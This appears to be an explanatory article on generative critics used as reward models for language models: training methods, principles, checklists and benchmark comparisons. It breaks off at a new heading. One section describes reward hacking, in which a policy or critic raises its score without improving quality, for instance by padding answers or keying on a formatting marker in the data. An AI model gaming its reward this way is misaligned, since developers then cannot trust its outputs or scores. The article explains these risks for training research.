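# Generative critics as reward models: training written critiques on human preferences, principles and checklists

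## What is a generative critic, and how does it differ from an ordinary reward model?

A generative critic is a language model that reads a response to a prompt, writes a review of it, and ends the review with a score or a preference. Developers use critics to grade other language models and to train them by reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward. An ordinary reward model, the older and still common tool, reads the same text but outputs only a number. Both kinds usually learn from records of which responses people preferred. With a critic, a person can also check the written argument, and a training procedure can reward it separately from the score. Researchers often call critics generative reward models (GRMs or GenRMs).

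### Rewards and preference labels

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces a response, which is assigned a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make responses with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes this update as the direction that would make a response more probable, multiplied by a number for how good the response was. Without that number, the algorithm can't determine whether to make the response more or less likely.

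A program can often score a maths solution or a piece of code by checking it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that most other requests have no answer key, and that what counts as a good response varies more from one request to the next. There is no single correct condolence letter, for example. People could grade such responses, but a training run may go through thousands or even millions of batches of them. So developers collect a limited number of human judgments and fit a model to them, called a reward model, which grades everything else.

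The judgments usually take the form of preference labels, which record which of two or more responses to the same prompt a judge found better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set the pattern for much later work. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses at a time; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That is respectable for such a loosely defined task, but roughly one label in four might have been reversed with a different judge. The labels also omit the reason for each preference, such as accuracy, tone or brevity.

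### Fitting a scalar reward model

To build a scalar reward model, developers take a language model and replace its last layer, the one that picks the next word, with a small layer that outputs a single number. They then fit that number to the preference labels with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is

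P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The formula turns the difference of 1.5 into a probability of about 0.82 that the judge prefers A. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the judge's actual choice. If the judge chose A, the loss is about 0.20 and the scores change little. If the judge chose B, which the model gave a probability of only 0.18, the loss is about 1.70 and the next update raises B's score and lowers A's.

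The Bradley–Terry prediction depends only on the difference between two scores, so 102.0 and 100.5 give the same prediction as any other pair 1.5 apart. A single score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses. (The InstructGPT team shifted all the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.) *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, lists ways in which real preferences break the assumptions behind using a single score at all: they drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, and have several dimensions at once. Lambert still considers Bradley–Terry a useful approximation that often works well.

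### What a critic writes

An invented example shows how the two kinds of model differ. A user asks for an explanation of why ice floats on water, in no more than 20 words. Response A reads: "Ice floats because water expands as it freezes. Its molecules lock into an open lattice, so a given volume of ice weighs less than the same volume of liquid water." Response B reads: "Water expands when it freezes, which makes ice less dense than the liquid around it."

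A scalar reward model might output 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B, the scores used above, and so predict an 82% chance that a person would choose A. Nothing in those two numbers reveals whether the lattice earned A its lead or mere length did, or whether the word limit had any effect. A critic that reads the same text might write this:

> Both responses name the right cause. Response A also describes how the molecules arrange themselves, which helps, but it runs to 30 words and the user allowed 20. Response B uses 15. An explicit limit matters more than one extra detail. Verdict: Response B.

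The last sentence is the verdict and everything before it is the critique. Anyone who doubts the critique can count the words.

The example's numbers are invented, so they are not evidence that critics judge better. A scalar model could also learn to put B first, given enough suitable labels. A critic could reach the right verdict, B, through an unsound critique, such as one claiming that A gets the physics wrong (a spurious success). Lambert remarks that generative models have tended to trail existing reward models on tests built for reward models. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, found accuracy nearer to a tie. Its best scalar model, with 8 billion parameters, picked the preferred response of a pair 69.97% of the time, against 69.77% for a general-purpose model of 235 billion parameters that scored whole lists of responses. The scalar model's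 rankings were far more consistent, at 57.95% against 16.34%. The larger model was prompted but not trained as a critic, so the result is stronger evidence against prompting a large general-purpose model than against critics in general.

Liu and colleagues sort reward models into three families by what they produce. A scalar model outputs a number. A semi-scalar model writes a critique and outputs a separate number. Wu (2025) writes in *Sailing by the Stars* that the two usually come from different output layers on the same network. A generative model produces only text, and a program extracts the score or preference from it.

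The program may extract the reward from a score the critic writes, say from 1 to 10, or from the probability the model assigned to its verdict. *Reward Auditor* (2025), for example, describes a reward equal to the log-probability of the letter "A" at the point where the critic names the better response. The second method should give finer gradations than whole-number scores, but *RRC* (2026) found that these largely disappear when the critic reasons first. The final probabilities are then so close to certainty that two responses of similar quality become hard to tell apart, presumably because the critique has already determined the verdict.

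A scalar model gives the same text the same score every time, but a critic that samples its words may write a different critique on each run and reach a different score, which makes the reward less stable. *IRPM* (2026) treats each written score as one random draw and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the draws. Liu and colleagues use the variation by summing the scores from several runs, which also gives a finer scale than ten whole numbers.

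### One response at a time, or two

The critic in the ice example compared two responses and chose one, which is called pairwise scoring. In pointwise scoring, the critic scores each response separately, perhaps 6 for A and 8 for B, and the response with the higher score is preferred.

Pairwise judgments suit preference labels, which are already comparisons, but the verdict may flip when the two responses swap places. A policy that trains on such verdicts can then receive contradictory rewards for the same pair, according to *Think Before You Score* (2026), a study of reward models for image generation. Pairwise scoring also takes more computation, which grows with the square of the number of responses, according to *RewardAnything* (2025), while the computation for pointwise scoring grows in proportion to that number. Sixteen responses need 16 separate readings, but they form 120 pairs.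 However, the same paper argues that a pointwise model can miss the differences between responses because it sees each one alone.

The meaning of "pointwise" is not quite settled. Wu uses it only when the model scores each response independently. Liu and colleagues also apply it to a critic that reads several responses together, as long as the critic gives each one its own score.

### Principles and checklists

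A critic may learn what makes a good response from preference labels alone, or developers may tell it through written principles. A principle is a plain-language statement of what makes a response good or bad, such as "respect explicit limits before adding detail". Liu and colleagues trace the use of principles to Constitutional AI, an earlier method that used hand-written criteria to guide language models.

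A principle can apply to any number of prompts, whereas a checklist is written for one prompt and breaks it into criteria that the critic judges separately. A checklist for the ice question might require the response to stay within 20 words, mention that ice is less dense than water, and give the cause. Response A fails the first item and passes the other two, while Response B passes all three. When the items carry weights or grades, the checklist becomes a rubric. If the word limit had a very small weight, the two responses would score almost the same, so the result depends heavily on choices someone makes before the critic reads the responses.

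### Group relative policy optimisation

Most recent methods for training critics use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. An earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second large network alongside the policy to predict how much reward to expect, and gives the policy credit for doing better than the prediction. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of a group of attempts as the baseline instead. Reinforcement learning textbooks also call the second network a "critic", but it writes no reviews and is unrelated to the critics discussed here.

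When a critic is the model in training, the procedure runs as follows. Take one input, for instance the ice question with its two responses, and suppose that the preference label favours B. Sample several critiques from the critic, each with its verdict. Give each one a reward, say 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. Then work out for each critique an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

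advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If three of four critiques end in B and the fourth ends in A, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages are about +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73. (These figures divide the squared deviations by the group size, as the formula in *expo* (2026) does.) The update makes the first three critiques more likely and the fourth less likely, with three times as much weight on the fourth as on each of the others. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing the probabilities.

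In the basic version, every word of a critique receives the same advantage. If one of the three successful critiques contains a false statement about Response A, the update reinforces that statement along with the rest.

If all four verdicts are right, or all four are wrong, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that a group whose members mostly share one score contributes almost nothing, however many of them were wrong. Training therefore depends on inputs that the critic sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) collects samples with nonzero advantages and updates the model only when they fill a batch. Larger groups also help because they are less likely to be all right or all wrong; *DeepSeekMath* sampled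 64 outputs for each question.

The same algorithm can train a policy against a finished critic. The group then consists of responses to a prompt, and the critic's verdicts supply the rewards.

### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

Policies and critics are both trained to raise a number that stands in for what people want. Reward hacking means raising that number without improving what it was meant to measure. If Response A in the invented example earned its 2.0 for length, a policy trained on that scalar model would learn to pad its answers. A critic in training can also hack the rule that scores its critiques.

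One common restraint is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and compare the probabilities that the two versions assign to the same words. The training objective subtracts the divergence, multiplied by a coefficient, from the reward, so moving away from the reference model helps only if it raises the reward by more than the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* set the coefficient at 0.04. Liu and colleagues chose a larger one for their critic, DeepSeek-GRM, to keep its output in the right format and to avoid severe biases.

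The penalty only limits how far the model moves, so it applies to real improvements and hacks alike. Lambert notes that KL penalties have become less common as training has shifted towards tasks with checkable answers, and that many reasoning projects now switch them off.

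## How does a critic learn from preference labels alone?

Suppose the preference label in the ice example favours Response B. That label fits a critique that counts the words, but also one that praises B's plainer style or wrongly reports a physics error in A. A scalar reward model can learn from the label without a reason, but a critic has to write one, and preference data contain no example critiques. These must come from a stronger model or from the critic's own attempts.

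A critic can also match the labels for a reason that nobody would accept. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that one subset of Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a collection of preference pairs, had a formatting marker that consistently appeared in the rejected responses but not in the preferred ones. A model could match the labels in this subset, which made up about 30% of the collection, by searching for the marker. They removed the subset before training their own critic.

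### Copying critiques from a stronger model

The simplest solution is to have a stronger model write critiques and train the critic to imitate them. This is done with supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each word in an example, given the words before it. According to *Self-Judge* (2024), Li and colleagues' 2023 critic, Auto-J, learned from GPT-4 in this way and produces both a critique and a score. *Reformatted Alignment* (2024) reports that Auto-J's training data covered 58 scenarios with queries from real users, and that changing the prompt switches it between comparing two responses and judging one.

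The verdict is only a word or two at the end of a long text, so the critic mostly imitates the stronger model's writing. The stronger model may also be wrong. Chen and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge just under 9,000 labelled pairs, and about 25% of its critiques ended in the wrong verdict. They gave OpenAI's o3 each failed critique and the right answer, and o3 wrote a corrected version. These corrections all agree with the labels, but o3 knew the answer before it started, so they may be justifications after the fact.

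Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, took a different route and left the critic untrained. They prompted a language model to critique each response separately, appended the critique to the response, and trained a scalar reward model on the combined text. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with one addition:

loss = −log σ( r(preferred response + its critique) − r(rejected response + its critique) − m )

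Here, r is the reward model's score, and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The margin m is larger when the human judge marked one response as much better, so the model has to separate those two scores further. The baseline used the same 5,000 human-labelled pairs and the same loss, but no critiques.

Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised the RewardBench score of a reward model built on Cohere's Command-35B base model from 56.5% to 68.0%. RewardBench is a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses, and these scores are averages over its four categories of chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Ye and colleagues estimate that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs.

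The baseline was very weak, however, choosing correctly on only 25% of the ordinary chat pairs, where random guessing would get 50%. The researchers also started from Command R, a version of the same model with further fine-tuning, and that reward model reached 69.5% without any critiques. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised this to 70.4%, while critiques from each of the other five models lowered it to between 61% and 66%. On PandaLM, a separate test set, all six sets of critiques reduced the Command R reward model's accuracy. Critiques from another model seem to help most when the reward model is poor and the model writing them is much stronger.

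### Adding a reward head to the critic

Critique-out-Loud (CLoud), which Ankner and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a semi-scalar model. It writes a critique, and then an extra output layer called a reward head produces the score. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes CLoud as a combination of written reasoning and Bradley–Terry reward modelling. The preference labels train the score, as in a scalar model, but CLoud still needs a separate strong model to supply critiques to learn from. Critic-RM, by Yu and colleagues, removes this need by having the model write its own critiques and filtering out the poor ones. The model is then trained to write critiques and predict rewards together.

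CLoud scored 82.8% on RewardBench in a table that Chen and colleagues compiled, with 97% on ordinary chat and 58% on hard chat. Several scalar models in the table scored above 90%, but they were trained on different data, so we can't tell from the gap whether CLoud's critiques helped or hurt.

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the critiques of CLoud and Critic-RM as mainly a by-product of the reward, not advice that someone could use to revise a response. This can happen with a reward head because its loss depends on the final score. The head takes both the response and the critique as input, so it can learn to score the response directly and give the critique little weight.

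### Keeping the judgments that match the label

Mahan and colleagues trained a critic without a reward head or critiques written by a stronger model. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, to compare two responses and name the better one. They automatically selected the judgments whose verdict matched the preference label and fine-tuned the model on them. The method adapts the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), which trains a model on the solutions it generates that reach the right answer.

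Selection alone achieved very little. The fine-tuned model scored 67.4% on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the 61,000-pair training dataset, while the original model scored 67.75%. The procedure kept judgments the model could already write and discarded the model's mistakes.

The researchers then put the mistakes to use through direct preference optimisation (DPO), an algorithm that learns from pairs of texts, one better and one worse. Here the better text was a judgment with the right verdict, and the worse text was a judgment of the same two responses with the wrong verdict:

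loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(right) / π_ref(right)) − log(π(wrong) / π_ref(wrong)) ] )

Here π(right) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole judgment with the right verdict, and π_ref(right) is the probability that the frozen reference model assigns to it. The loss falls when training makes the right judgment more likely relative to the wrong one. The constant β sets how strongly the loss responds to such changes.

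This version, STaR-DPO, reached 73.9% accuracy on UltraFeedback, about the same as a Bradley–Terry scalar model trained on the same pairs (73–74%). But on RewardBench, which neither model had trained on, STaR-DPO scored 81.9% and the scalar model scored less than 79%.

The contrast was sharper when Mahan and colleagues trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of maths, code and logic problems. On held-out UltraInteract pairs, the scalar model scored about 94% and STaR-DPO scored 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning category, the scalar model did worse than chance, while STaR-DPO reached 87.2%. The scalar model had apparently learned features of UltraInteract that don't identify good reasoning elsewhere.

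Mahan and colleagues also varied who wrote the training critiques. A model trained only on GPT-4's critiques scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench, worse on both than the same model before training. When GPT-4 supplied only the first round of critiques and the model trained on its own judgments for two more rounds, the scores rose to 71.7% and 78.3%. In another experiment, the author of the critiques had the right answer in advance, much as o3 did for RM-R1. This critic matched STaR-DPO on UltraFeedback but fell below the untrained model on RewardBench. The researchers suspect that critiques unlike the model's own writing are easy for it to reproduce on familiar prompts but guide its judgments poorly on new ones.

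### Rewarding the right verdict

Reinforcement learning, usually with GRPO, gives the critic an outcome reward, which depends only on whether its verdict matches the preference label. The critic trains on new judgments it generates as it learns, including its mistakes, rather than on a fixed set of selected judgments.

RM-R1 combines this with imitation. The version built on Qwen 2.5, a family of open chat models, first learns to imitate critiques written by Claude and o3, then trains on about 64,000 further comparisons. It writes seven judgments for each comparison, and each judgment receives a reward of +1 if its verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong. The critic is prompted to classify the request first. If the request involves maths, code or multi-step inference, the critic solves the problem itself before comparing the responses. For a chat request, it writes a weighted rubric, justifies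 it and applies it.

Chen and colleagues measured what each part of their training recipe added on a 32-billion-parameter model. Before training, the model scored 85.8% on RewardBench. Reinforcement learning with rewards for the right verdict and the right format raised this to 89.5%. Adding rubrics to the prompt raised it further to 90.1%, adding the classification step to 90.8%, and adding the initial imitation stage to 91.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from reinforcement learning without any of these additions.

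Chen and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to add reinforcement learning after imitation. Suppose a shortcut, such as always choosing the longer response, gives the right verdict for 90% of all comparisons. Developers usually collect imitation data by keeping good judgments, and in that filtered set the shortcut may be right 99% of the time. A critic that abandons the shortcut then improves its imitation accuracy by only one percentage point, which may be too small a gain to affect training. In reinforcement learning over the full range of comparisons, the same change improves accuracy by ten points. But the proof assumes that the labels always reflect real quality. In the Skywork subset with the formatting marker, a critic that looked for the marker would receive the full reward.

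An example from the same work shows how coarse the signal is. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A critic trained without the imitation stage gives the most weight to relevance, omits accuracy from its rubric, and wrongly picks the longer list of symptoms. RM-R1 gives accuracy a weight of 40% and picks the right response, partly on the grounds that "vision loss" is atypical of the disease. That objection is doubtful, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina. Yet a critique like this one would earn the same +1 as one without the error.

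Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used no human labels in *J1*. For 17,000 prompts from real chats, they had a language model alter the request and answer the altered version, so the answer was by construction a worse response to the original. Another 5,000 pairs came from maths problems, with a wrong solution as the rejected response. The critic received a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise.

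EvalPlanner, an earlier critic, learned from the same 22,000 pairs through two rounds of DPO, so it can be compared fairly closely with J1. On Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that covers human preferences and factual or mathematical correctness, J1 scored 59.8% with 8 billion parameters, against 54.1% for EvalPlanner. With 70 billion parameters, J1 scored 69.6% and EvalPlanner 67.9%. EvalPlanner was slightly ahead on RewardBench at the larger size, by 93.8% to 93.3%. These results favour reinforcement learning over DPO, particularly for small critics, but the comparison doesn't include a scalar model trained on the same pairs.

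Small score differences between such recipes need careful interpretation. Whitehouse and colleagues report that penalizing wrong verdicts made J1 marginally worse overall. Accuracy fell from 73.4% to 70.8% on RM-Bench, a test of subtle errors and stylistic bias, but rose by 2.9 points on another benchmark. However, the standard GRPO formula produces the same advantages for rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −1 as for 1, 1, 1 and 0. If J1's training used that formula, the two versions differed only by chance, and gaps of two or three points may be ordinary variation between training runs.

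The starting model also matters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) introduced a human-labelled dataset and trained a scalar reward model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. It failed to train a critic from the same model with reinforcement learning, and succeeded only after switching to a related model that already reasoned before answering.

Later, *Think Twice* (2025) extended the method by having the critic reason in two turns instead of one. Its 14-billion-parameter model averaged 84.2% on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, which broadly tests helpfulness and harmlessness. The best RM-R1 model averaged 81.5% with more than twice as many parameters. By October 2026, *EnGRICH* (2026) had used imitation, DPO and GRPO as baselines for a method that adds human-written critiques.

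### Training on unlabelled comparisons

All these methods need a label for every pair, from either a person or a construction rule. In self-training, a model labels new data itself and then learns from those labels, so developers can use far more text. The model may also learn from its own errors, because there are no known correct labels to check against.

*GRAM* (2025) combined the two kinds of data by putting a large unsupervised stage before supervised fine-tuning on labelled comparisons. *GRAM-R²* (2025) applies self-training to rationales, using unlabelled data to train a model that outputs both a preference and a rationale for it. Its developers at Northeastern University in Shenyang report that it outperformed several strong scalar and generative baselines at ranking responses, at adapting to new tasks, and as a reward model for training policies. They present it as a general-purpose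 base that needs little or no further fine-tuning for a new task. The reported gains support the whole procedure, including the additional data, and don't isolate the benefit of the rationales.

### Does writing the critique improve the verdict?

A critic usually differs from a scalar model in several ways, including its training data, size and algorithm, so the best evidence of the critique's effect comes from experiments that remove the critique and keep most other things the same.

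Mahan and colleagues compared verdicts given with and without written reasoning, both before and after training. When they prompted the untrained Llama model to name the better response immediately, it scored 52.25% on UltraFeedback, barely above chance. When it reasoned first, it scored 67.75%. They then trained a version on the same labels to output only the verdict. On data like its training data, this made up for the missing critique, and the model scored 73–74%, level with STaR-DPO, which is trained to reason first.

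On RewardBench, the trained critic (STaR-DPO) kept a lead over the version that output only a verdict, 81.9% to 78.9%. However, each critic's score came from a majority vote over 32 judgments, and the researchers report that voting adds 3.8 points on RewardBench for models trained on UltraFeedback. If that applies to STaR-DPO, a single critique would score about 78.1%, slightly below the verdict-only version. The same adjustment would still leave the critic ahead in RewardBench's reasoning category, where it led by 16.4 points, since voting added 4.9 points after training on UltraInteract.

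Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison with RM-R1's data and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| What the model learned to write | Training data | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | About 9,000 pairs | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Critique by Claude or o3, then verdict | Same pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
| Verdict only | Full data | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Critique, then verdict (RM-R1) | Full data | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

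The critique makes almost no difference on RewardBench but a substantial one on RMB. The last two rows also differ in training algorithm, because the model that wrote only verdicts learned by imitation alone, while RM-R1 also used reinforcement learning. The first two rows are better matched, although the model may have learned things from the critiques by Claude and o3 that it could not have learned from the labels.

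Another of their experiments addresses that possibility. They took the model that had learned from the critiques and trained it further to output only the verdict. Its RMB score was then 65.4%, about the same as for models that had never learned from critiques. So having studied good critiques was apparently not enough, and the model had to write one when it judged. (The further training may also have erased some of what it had learned.)

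Chen and colleagues trained several versions of a 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 with critique limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens (words or word fragments), and average accuracy rose with the limit. But a longer text gives the model more room for any kind of computation, including solving the user's problem, so this experiment can't separate the benefit of the critique from that of the extra computation.

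There is also direct evidence that the written argument often doesn't determine the verdict. Whitehouse and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses and found that the 8-billion-parameter J1 changed its verdict on 36.8% of the PPE correctness pairs. Only the order differed, so in each of these cases one of the two critiques must have ended in the wrong verdict. A reward that required the right verdict in both orders reduced the changes to 28.7%. A pointwise version, which scores each response separately, can't be affected by the order, but it gave both responses the same score in 9.4% of cases.

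A more decisive test would keep the critic fixed and replace its critique with one that contains a deliberate error, or with a critique of different responses. If the verdict stayed the same, the critique would have had little influence on it. Ye and colleagues ran similar experiments with six critique authors, but they trained a new reward model for each author. Their results show that the quality of a critique affects what a reward model can learn from it. They don't measure how much a trained critic relies on its own critique.

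### Where scalar models still win

In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, a scalar model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scored highest on RewardBench with 95.1%, while their best critic scored 91.4%. *Think Twice* found the same scalar model ahead half a year later, and concluded that models that write a critique before scoring don't consistently beat scalar ones. It puts RM-R1 and similar models, which reason at greater length, in a separate group that did better above 14 billion parameters.

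The order reverses on RM-Bench, where the strongest RM-R1 model scored 91.8% on maths pairs and 74.1% on code, compared with 65.6% and 56.8% for INF-ORM. On safety the two were nearly equal, with 95.4% for RM-R1 and 94.8% for INF-ORM. INF-ORM was slightly better on the comparisons the benchmark grades as easy, with 91.8% to RM-R1's 89.5%. On the hard ones it scored 44.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing, while RM-R1 scored 76.7%.

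PPE measures agreement with human preferences separately from correctness, while other benchmarks mix the two. A 27-billion-parameter scalar model from DeepSeek agreed with people's choices 68.3% of the time, against 66.3% for the 70-billion-parameter J1. J1 did better on correctness, with 72.9% against 66.7%. DeepSeek also trained a critic of the same size as its scalar model, DeepSeek-GRM, and J1's comparison lists 237,000 preference pairs for each. The scalar model scored 67.5% overall, against 62.2% for DeepSeek-GRM, and stayed ahead when the critic combined 32 judgments.

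Critics therefore have their clearest advantage where a judge can work out the answer, as in maths and code, because writing lets the model reason step by step. Human preferences in ordinary conversation depend more on taste, and a scalar model can learn patterns in people's choices without putting them into words. Results on RMB don't fit this explanation as well, since most of its scenarios concern general helpfulness, yet the best RM-R1 model beat INF-ORM by 73.0% to 70.5%.

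### The cost in generated text

A scalar model generates no text. During training, the pairwise versions of J1 settled at around 500 tokens per judgment, and the pointwise version at 300 to 400. RM-R1 could use up to 8,192 tokens.

The number of tokens a critic generates grows quickly when it supplies rewards for a group of responses. With 16 responses to one prompt, a pointwise critic that writes 350 tokens per response generates 5,600 tokens, while a pairwise critic that compares all 120 pairs at 500 tokens each generates 60,000. Voting multiplies the total again. For the 8-billion-parameter J1, 32 judgments of one pair take about 16,000 tokens, and they raised its PPE score from 59.8% to 61.3%.

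Chen and colleagues argue that much of the delay is avoidable. The policy can write the next batch of responses while the critic judges the current one, so each step takes only as long as the slower of the two. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computation. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines a scalar and a generative reward model for efficiency.

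## Where do the principles come from, and do they improve the judgments?

A written principle can determine which response a critic prefers. In the ice example, a critic told to respect explicit limits should prefer Response B, while one told to favour the fuller explanation should prefer Response A. The developers can write the principle before training, the user can write it at the time of judging, or the critic can generate it after reading the request.

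### Developers write them before training

Anthropic described the best-known early method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The company wanted to train a chatbot, without human labels for harm, to explain its objections to harmful requests instead of dodging them. It wrote a short list of principles, which it called a constitution. A language model then compared two responses to the same prompt and chose the one that better fit a principle from the list. Anthropic trained a preference model, a type of scalar reward model, on these choices.

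Anthropic's reasons for using written principles included transparency and speed. People can read the principles, and developers can change the objective without collecting new human labels. But the preference model is trained only on the choices and doesn't take the principles as input, so developers who change a principle have to generate new choices and retrain the model.

### Users supply them when the critic judges

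*SALMON* (2023) made the principles part of the reward model's input, so editing them changes the reward without retraining the model. Its developers wrote 31 principles and used the method to build an assistant, Dromedary-2. As a proof of concept, they switched principles to make the trained policy more helpful, more honest or less harmful, and to reduce needless refusals. They describe this as full control over the reward model's preferences, a strong claim to base on a few demonstrations. According to *RewardAnything*, SALMON's developers released the assistant but not the reward model, and never systematically tested it on unfamiliar principles.

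The RewardAnything team, from Peking University and WeChat AI, trained a critic to follow unfamiliar principles. They wrote 200 principles covering content, structure, tone, logic and style, used 150 for training, and put the other 50 into a new benchmark, RABench. The critic, which has 8 billion parameters, reads a principle, a prompt and a list of responses, reasons in writing, and then scores and ranks the responses.

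The correct rankings came from four large models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judged the responses by the given principle, and an algorithm kept the longest ordering that enough of them supported, for example three of the four. The team then trained the critic with GRPO, using a reward that penalises large mistakes more than small ones. If three responses deserve scores of 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two lowers the reward more than swapping the last two. For RABench, two people also checked every ranking, and the team kept the 1,002 that both accepted.

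On RABench, the critic ranked 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B, the model it started from. GPT-4.1 scored 82.5%, but it had also helped set the correct rankings. When the team replaced reinforcement learning with imitation of the same training data, accuracy fell to 62.3%, well below the starting model. Turning off the original critic's written reasoning at test time lowered its accuracy from 81.9% to 73.9%.

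The team also trained and tested a version without principles, which scored 67.4%. The 14.5-point gap suggests that the full critic uses the principles it receives. Yet 67.4% is far above chance for a model that isn't told which principle determined the ranking. Many of the preferred responses are probably also better by ordinary standards, so a critic can do fairly well on RABench while ignoring the principle.

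The wording of a principle also matters. The team tested this on the hard part of RM-Bench, which often pairs a correct, concise response with an incorrect one that is longer and better formatted. Asking for "accurate and detailed" responses sometimes worked worse than the almost empty principle "Good responses are preferred". The best results came from a principle that also explained what to do when accuracy and detail conflict. That principle said a correct, concise response always beats an incorrect, detailed one, which is how the benchmark labels these pairs, so part of the improvement came from giving the critic the benchmark's own labeling rule.

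*RewardAnything* reported an overall RM-Bench score of 86.4%, the best in its comparison. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects this to 83.1%, because the benchmark averages over its four domains and *RewardAnything* had averaged over individual samples. The corrected score is slightly below the 83.9% of the strongest RM-R1 critic, which has four times as many parameters. *RLBFF* also found that the order of the responses strongly affected RewardAnything's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of factual and logical correctness. The model was 77.1% accurate when the better response came first and 65.1% accurate when it came second.

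A principle can also replace preference data when developers train a policy. The RewardAnything team wrote one detailed principle about handling unsafe requests and used the critic's scores to train Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts. The trained model refused slightly fewer safe requests than before, and when it refused unsafe ones, it more often expressed sympathy and offered an alternative.

### Extracting principles from people's comments

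Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA took their principles from criticism that people had already written. Their dataset had 40,821 prompts, each with two responses and up to three paragraph-length comments on each response. DeepSeek-V3 read the comments and listed the principles they implied, such as clarity or accuracy of information. It also recorded whether the response satisfied each principle and quoted the supporting words from the comment.

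The researchers removed extracted principles whose quotation did not match the comment and those that a response only partly satisfied. They then kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same response had raised something similar. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Merging the annotators' versions left 33,000, with 1,414 distinct wordings. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and their majority answer agreed with the extracted principle 88.9% of the time.

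Wang and colleagues call this kind of data binary flexible feedback. The reward model reads a prompt, one response and one principle, and answers yes or no. The reward is

reward = log P(yes) − log P(no)

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1, the reward is about 2.2. Users can supply any principle at judging time.

The researchers trained one model that answers immediately and another that reasons first. The table compares both with a Bradley–Terry model trained on similar data with the same prompts and responses. PrincipleBench, the researchers' own benchmark, has 487 items. Each pairs a response that all three human annotators judged to satisfy a principle, such as avoiding repetition, with one that all three judged not to.

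| Model | Reads a principle? | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry scalar model | No | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Immediate yes or no | Yes | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Reasoning, then yes or no | Yes | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

Principles seem to help in the first two rows, though the comparison favours the second model. For each benchmark category, the researchers chose the principle that described it best, which gave that model a hint the Bradley–Terry model couldn't use. When they used "accuracy of information" as the principle throughout, the second model's scores dropped to 81.9 on RM-Bench and 70.9 on JudgeBench, still 3.4 and 2.0 points above the Bradley–Terry model. Those smaller gaps are a fairer estimate of the gain from training on principles.

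The Bradley–Terry model came within 2.1 points of the best score on PrincipleBench without any principle in its input. The response that satisfies the principle is apparently often the better one overall, as on RABench.

The model that reasons first did worse on PrincipleBench than every scalar model in the comparison. Wang and colleagues suspect that critics built on reasoning models focus on correctness and give too little weight to matters such as clarity and repetition. Their two models also started from different base models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from reasoning.

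The researchers then used the reasoning model's rewards to train a Qwen3-32B policy, without showing the policy any principles. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with the Bradley–Terry rewards instead raised the score to 47.5.

### Can a critic write its own?

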